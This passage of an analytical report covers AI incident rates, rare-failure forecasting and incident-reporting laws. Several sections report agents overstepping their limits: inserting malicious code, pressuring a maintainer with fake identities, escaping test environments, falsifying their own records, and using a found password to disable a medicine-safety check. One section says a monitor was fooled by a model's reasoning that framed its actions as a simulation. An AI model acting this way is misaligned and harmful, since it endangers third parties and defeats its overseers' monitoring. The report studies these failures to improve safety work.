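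AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI's counts also allow a breakdown by model:

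| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends partly on which models AISI chose. It would have been about 21% with Mythos 5 alone and about 1% without Mythos 5.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent posted public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. In the one GPT-5.6 Sol run on the list, for example, OpenAI says the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as 40 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

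None of these figures estimates the rate in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the companies' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access without telling them what they could use it for. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

To turn a test result into a deployment rate, one would have to multiply it by the share of real use in which the same conditions hold, then add the failures that happen under other conditions. Suppose one agent task in 100,000 combines open internet access, no filters and an apparently impossible goal. At a failure rate of 8.2%, those tasks alone would produce 0.82 failures per million agent tasks, or 820 for a company whose agents carry out a billion. No one has published the actual share of tasks that meet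 these conditions. OpenAI recommends building tests that match real use in task type and length, which would reduce the mismatch, but a company can only do that for uses it already knows about.

### The same model at 0% and 82%

The choice of denominator can change a rate as much as the conditions do. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins to the systems of three real organisations, a rate of about 1 in 23,500.

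In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, dating from January, among transcripts that the first search had left out. It then searched 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure.

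The larger total gives a lower rate because it includes training episodes and tests unrelated to hacking, in which a break-in was never likely, not because the models had become safer. The July total is closer to the relevant exposure, but US Rep. Casar's office complained to Anthropic that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test it covers. All seven runs also took place in tests built by one outside partner, and four of them hit the same company, so they are closer to one or two independent events than to seven.

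Anthropic later built simulated versions of the recent incidents to see how often its models would misbehave in them. Together with AISI's runs, they give four results for Mythos 5:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenges | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| Simulated hacking challenge with no permitted solution | Severe harm, such as planting malicious code | 82% |
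| Simulated coding work with an obstacle | An attempt to leave the test environment | 59% |
| Simplified replay of the Hugging Face attack | An attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% |

Anthropic warns that the simulated rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment. The rates are more useful for comparing models that face the same test. In the simulated hacking challenge, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, caused severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs. Their difference from Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but the two-point difference between them could easily be.

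The training records allow a rough check on whether mild misbehaviour predicts worse misbehaviour. Late in training, an automated classifier found Opus 5 arguing its way around a rule in 2.7% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 in 2.5%. Anthropic also checked certain computer and website tasks for reckless or dishonest acts that the model justified by saying the site was simulated, and found them in about 0.21% of Opus 5's episodes and 0.022% of Mythos 5.1's. An analyst who assumed that Opus 5's ratio of mild to worse behaviour also held for Mythos 5.1 would have overestimated the worse kind about ninefold. The two models trained on different mixes of tasks, which may explain some of the difference in their rates of worse behaviour.

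### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A thousand test questions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from the same questions. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested its models.

Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that gets a refusal today might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*, and it can differ enormously between two questions that both passed the test. The forecast has four steps:

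1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test question, either by collecting many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest values and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such questions are. Out of 1,000 questions, the worst represents one question in 1,000 and the tenth worst represents one in 100. Fit a straight line.
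4. Extend the line to, say, one question in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line on this plot means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a dangerous answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 questions, or a chance of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 questions, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 questions would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong.

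Many small risks can also add up, even when no single question is dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then measured the true value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of it 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

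The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These errors are less serious than they sound because the average absolute difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02, so the large relative errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions instead of the worst ten.

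The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a setting without attackers. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as one telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power or keep it from being switched off. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where the model never chose that option in the small test, the average error was 0.14.

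The pharmacy chain could use the method on the chatbot's answers about doses. It could ask the chatbot 1,000 real questions 100 times each, then forecast the worst answer it would give to the 50,000 questions it gets in a month. This would require 100,000 answers, but no customer would have to be injured, and near misses that nobody would have noticed could be used as evidence. The nuclear regulator's scores use near misses at reactors in a similar way, though they rely on an engineering model of the plant.

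The main limitation is that the test questions have to resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source and didn't study what happens when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. They never extrapolated beyond a thousandfold increase, while a popular chatbot answers billions of questions. They expect the line to continue, but they fit it to only ten points, and any small error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate with every further factor of ten.

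### Counting alerts by severity

Companies that monitor their own agents can count alerts at each level of severity and divide by the number of sessions checked. OpenAI has published such a count for its internal coding agents. Its monitor checked tens of millions of sessions over five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately provoking the agents.

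If the monitor checked 20 million sessions, the 1,000 moderate alerts amount to one per 20,000 sessions. The severity ratio has no upper limit because there were no top-level alerts, but it does have a lower one. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to three, so the ratio is probably at least 330 moderate alerts to each top-level one. If half of the 1,000 were staff tests, the minimum drops to about 170.

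This ratio counts alerts, so it depends on what the monitor can recognise. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning, which described everything as a simulation, misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor with the same weakness could report no severe alerts in a month that contained several severe failures.

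A count of zero can also mean that monitoring was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled both blocking and logging of dangerous biological content. When Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts, a model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. The remaining 440, about three per million contractor chats, would not have appeared in the alert log.

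### Predicting how many reports will arrive

An organisation also has to decide how many analysts to hire. One statistical model, fitted to the AI Incident Database, projects that annual recorded incidents will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Applied to the 233 incidents recorded in 2024, that would be about 1,400 to 2,600 a year. One analyst spending half an hour on each could still read them all. The forecast doesn't cover customer complaints and automatic alerts, which create the workloads that overwhelm a team.

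The model assumes that incidents occur independently and that their number grows by a constant factor each year, with the factor changing in 2021. In a test that withheld the totals for 2022 to 2024, the model didn't beat a simple average of recent years every time, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when incidents surged. Three years are too few to show whether a 90% interval contains the true total nine times out of ten, and a model that assumes steady growth will look good in any year when growth is fast.

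It also forecasts the number of records rather than the number of failures. One person compiled about half of the database's reports, so the total could fall sharply if that person stopped. A new way to report can make the total jump, as NASA found when air traffic controllers got their own reporting programme, an increase that no earlier trend line would have predicted.

An organisation that samples its minor records depends much less on such forecasts. If reports triple, the pharmacy chain can examine one in 60 instead of one in 20. It will still read about 600 minor reports a year, and its estimates will have about the same relative error.

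## Reporting rules and proposals: what to collect and what to examine first

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have required companies to report the most serious AI failures to the authorities. Companies can still decide how many minor errors, such as wrong closing times, to log.

### What companies must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | In force |
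|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
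| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, as above | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53: frontier models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases | Since 1 January 2026 |
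| New York's RAISE Act: frontier models | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A supplier must report an incident once it establishes that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Finding the cause can take longer than the deadlines allow, so the supplier may send an incomplete report and complete it later, according to *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna.

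The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to the dates in the table, which come from the law firm VdA. Article 73 depends on those rules, so it will probably produce few reports before then. The same reform lets the European Commission's AI Office centrally supervise two groups of systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as systems built on the supplier's own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines.

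Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't specify how many days they have to report an incident. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack on Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

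Almost all of these triggers require actual harm. If the EU classed the pharmacy chain's chatbot as high-risk, its supplier would have to report the case of the child who went to hospital, but not the double dose that the pharmacist caught.

The exception is California's deception clause, which Sidhu and colleagues single out because it can cover an event before any harm occurs. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York adopted the clause along with the rest of California's definition. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the reporting threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

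The clause leaves a lot to interpretation. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so this clause is the only part of California's definition that could plausibly apply. Some of the agents falsified commands in their own records, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. But the falsifications METR found were small and obvious, and OpenAI could argue that they did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

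Once all four rules apply, regulators should have better counts of serious failures than any news-based database. But they will have almost no reports of minor incidents, so they won't be able to calculate a severity ratio. Outsiders may see little of the reports. California's emergency office has to give lawmakers an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but the law exempts the reports from public records requests.

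### Whether companies should have to report near misses

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a much broader rule for the United States, under which companies would report near misses as well as incidents that did harm. One of their examples of a near miss is a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign when there is no other car at the junction. Reporting would be voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. They would exclude general issues and risks because these could overwhelm the system.

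They argue that a near miss resembles a harmful incident in everything but the outcome, so it can reveal a new danger early and show what prevented the harm. They doubt that voluntary reports are enough, because in an earlier paper for CSET, their research centre at Georgetown, they found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would start by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and inviting voluntary reports of the rest. They warn that broad criteria would hide real threats among low-priority reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, would similarly require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure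 and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would make all reporting voluntary and accept a wide range of incidents and hazards.

Requiring a separate report for every near miss could be expensive. NASA spends roughly $24 on each aviation report. At that rate, a regulator would need $96 million to process reports on the 4 million bad conversations about self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million.

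Companies would also have to find these conversations and write them up. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and could produce information of little use. He also thinks reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replies that a well-designed system would lower that risk, because a company that learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That defence would not help a company that reported 300 near misses and fixed nothing, because its own reports would be evidence of negligence.

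The best argument for the broader rule is that small harms can add up. Sidhu and colleagues cite the view that reporting all incidents would help regulators notice harms that seem insignificant individually. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a related criticism of the draft guidelines for Article 73, arguing that they deal only with one system failing on one occasion. Its examples include the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. No single algorithm malfunctioned, and a driver who paid a little more per litre had no serious incident to report.

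That is a good reason to collect data on minor harms, but not necessarily to make companies report each one separately. Neither the employer nor the applicants would have recognised a single rejection by the biased hiring program as an incident, so even a duty to report every incident might have produced no reports. A duty to publish rejection rates by group would have revealed the difference.

Both camps expect the threshold to change with experience. Dixon and Frase think regulators can refine the scope of mandatory reporting once they have more data. Gailmard and colleagues would begin narrowly and widen the rule later, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring medical products. NHTSA, by contrast, began by requiring reports of every driverless-car crash, however minor, and after four years stopped requiring many of them.

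Starting with a broad reporting rule takes more resources at first, but the regulator can then use the reports to decide what to drop. A regulator that starts with a narrow rule may never hear about the minor events that would justify widening it, unless enough people report them voluntarily.

### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Compulsory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, while reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. Wei and Heim don't rule out making near-miss reports compulsory, but they note a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it did no harm.

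Wei and Heim conclude that compulsory reporting may not be enough. It can supply most of a regulator's information. One analysis estimated that manufacturers, who are required to report, file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. But severe events are rare, and voluntary reports can add information about near misses and known flaws. They also advise against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine are less likely to report.

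Voluntary systems fail when companies don't join them. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation reporting system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. These companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. They also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

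Poorly worded laws can make compulsory reporting fail. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their disclosure laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

A duty to report "near misses" would give AI companies similar room for interpretation. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet without permission and failed. Companies might classify such an event as a near miss or as evidence that their safeguards work.

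Wei and Heim don't say which threshold would suit AI or compare the full costs and benefits of reporting. Their evidence fits a compromise in which the law requires reports of a few precisely defined near misses. Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems, including one for near collisions in the air that they list as compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers. Nuclear plant operators must also report certain events that harm nobody. California's deception clause takes the same approach, but its wording is much less precise than "two aircraft came too close".

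### Which reports to examine first

Whoever receives incident reports has to decide which to read first. The FDA considers how serious an event was, whether it was unexpected and whether the product caused it. In cybersecurity, a standard calculator scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. AI has no equivalent, though Dixon and Frase list seven factors that affect severity, such as how many people the harm affected and whether they could opt out. They leave turning these factors into a rating to later research.

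An organisation could rank AI reports by actual harm, potential harm, novelty, recurrence, growth in exposure or ease of repair. The choice matters a great deal, as it would if the pharmacy chain received these four reports on the same morning:

- *The overdose.* The chatbot confused pounds with kilograms, and a child spent three nights in hospital. This happens about once a month, and the chain has known the cause since the last case. Questions about doses grow by 2% a month. A reliable repair would take two weeks.
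- *The agent.* An AI agent that orders stock found an administrator's password in a shared file. It used the password to turn off the software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of medicines. The shops were closed, and staff turned the check back on before they opened. Nobody at the chain had seen an agent do this before. Use of the agent grows by 10% a month, and restricting what it can reach would take two months.
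- *The closing time.* The chatbot's timetable is out of date, which causes 1,000 wasted trips a month. The chain has known this for a year. Use is steady, and the repair would take an hour.
- *The missing item.* A new assistant for repeat prescriptions sometimes leaves a medicine off the order. In its first month, 20 customers went a day or two without their blood pressure tablets. Use doubles every month, and the repair would take two days.

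| Criterion | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm to the worst-affected person | Overdose | Missing item | Closing time | Agent |
| Potential harm | Agent | Overdose | Missing item | Closing time |
| Novelty | Agent | Missing item | Overdose | Closing time |
| Recurrence | Closing time | Missing item | Overdose | Agent |
| Growth in exposure | Missing item | Agent | Overdose | Closing time |
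| Ease of repair | Closing time | Missing item | Overdose | Agent |

Every report comes first on at least one criterion. Adding up each report's places is a poor way to decide which to examine first. The missing item would come first, with the lowest total of 12, mainly because it comes second on four criteria. The overdose would follow with 15, the agent with 16 and the closing time with 17. That puts the agent only one point ahead of the closing time, although the agent turned off a safeguard against fatal mistakes and the closing time only causes people a short wasted journey.

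The total is misleading because it combines reasons to repair something with reasons to investigate it. The chain should keep two lists.

The overdose should be first on the repair list. The chain can stop the chatbot today from answering questions about children's doses until the repair is ready. It should also change the administrator's password, which takes minutes, even though the full repair will take two months. The closing time comes next, ahead of the missing item, because an hour's work would prevent 1,000 wasted trips a month.

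The agent comes first for investigation. Staff know how it got the password, but not why it turned off the check, what else it could have reached or whether other agents have done the same. The missing item comes second because it is new and growing. If use keeps doubling every month and the error rate stays the same, in six months 1,280 customers a month will miss their tablets. Even if the error rate fell by a tenth every month, which Mengesha and colleagues would class as mitigating, the number would still reach about 680.

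The overdose needs less investigation because the chain already knows the technical cause, though somebody should find out why nobody fixed it after the last case. If this were the first overdose and its cause were unknown, it would belong at or near the top of both lists.

Potential harm is the hardest of the six to judge, because it is possible to imagine a way that almost any failure could have killed somebody. The chain can make its guesses more consistent by multiplying probabilities, as the nuclear regulator does. For example, the check might normally stop four dangerous combinations a day. If pharmacists would miss one in ten of these without it, and one in five of those missed would cause serious injury, a day without the check would cause an average of 4 × 1/10 × 1/5, or 0.08 serious injuries. That is eight times the score of the dangerous dose that a pharmacist still had a chance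 to catch.

Even so, 0.08 may be much too low. It covers only the one safeguard that the agent turned off, and an agent that does this once may turn off something more important next time. Novelty should therefore be a separate criterion, because the chain can't be used to calculate the risk of a path that nobody has thought of.

### Different levels of detail

The same criteria can determine how much detail to record about each report. The pharmacy chain, which receives about 12,000 minor reports and 12 serious ones a year, could divide its time like this:

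| Treatment | Reports a year | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investigation of serious failures with unclear causes, near misses with grave potential and new kinds of failure | 15 | 100 hours | 1,500 |
| Structured record of other serious failures and of near misses that could have injured somebody | 100 | 2 hours | 200 |
| Random sample of the rest | 600 | 30 minutes | 300 |
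| One-line log of every report | 12,000 | 1 minute | 200 |

This takes 2,200 hours, or a little over one person's working year, and more than two-thirds of the time goes to 15 reports.

Structured records need the same fields every time so that analysts can compare them. Dixon and Frase suggest fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the system's technical details, existing safeguards and the response. Proposed forms differ in how much detail they require about causes. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template begins with open questions about what went wrong and leaves the definitive cause to a final report, while the OECD and CSET forms require detailed categories from the start. The Commission's approach seems better for a first report, because a company that has to choose a cause within two days may choose the wrong one. But it works only if somebody follows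 up, since open questions with little guidance can produce uninformative answers.

Reports also need a way to move up a level. The chain could open a full investigation whenever a count doubles within a month, the random sample includes an unfamiliar failure, or a failure returns after a repair. The missing item might start as a structured record and move up after its second month. A similar rule at OpenAI would have applied when agents regained internet access after the July repair, but only if somebody had noticed.

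A regulator doesn't need everything a company keeps. Wei and Heim found that national and international systems concentrate on severe incidents, incidents that could escalate, and incidents with lessons for a whole industry, while local systems are better suited to handling the rest. AI companies could report the most serious events in full immediately, send structured records every few months, and provide only counts and exposure figures for minor incidents.

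The reports should also go to as few places as possible. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. Gailmard and colleagues propose sending AI incident reports through existing systems where possible, so that a failure in a medical device is reported to the FDA.

Several parts of this design are already in use. Mandatory reporting of serious failures is common in other industries and has begun for the most capable AI models. NASA gives aviation reports different levels of attention, and Anthropic has sampled its training records. Federal investigators examine some crashes of self-driving cars.

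Other parts are still proposals. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate all kinds of significant AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but can't punish anyone. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a one-off that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. None of the four rules in force or forthcoming requires companies to submit counts or random samples of minor incidents.

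Voluntary near-miss reporting between rival AI companies may be the hardest part to achieve, given how few railway companies joined their scheme.
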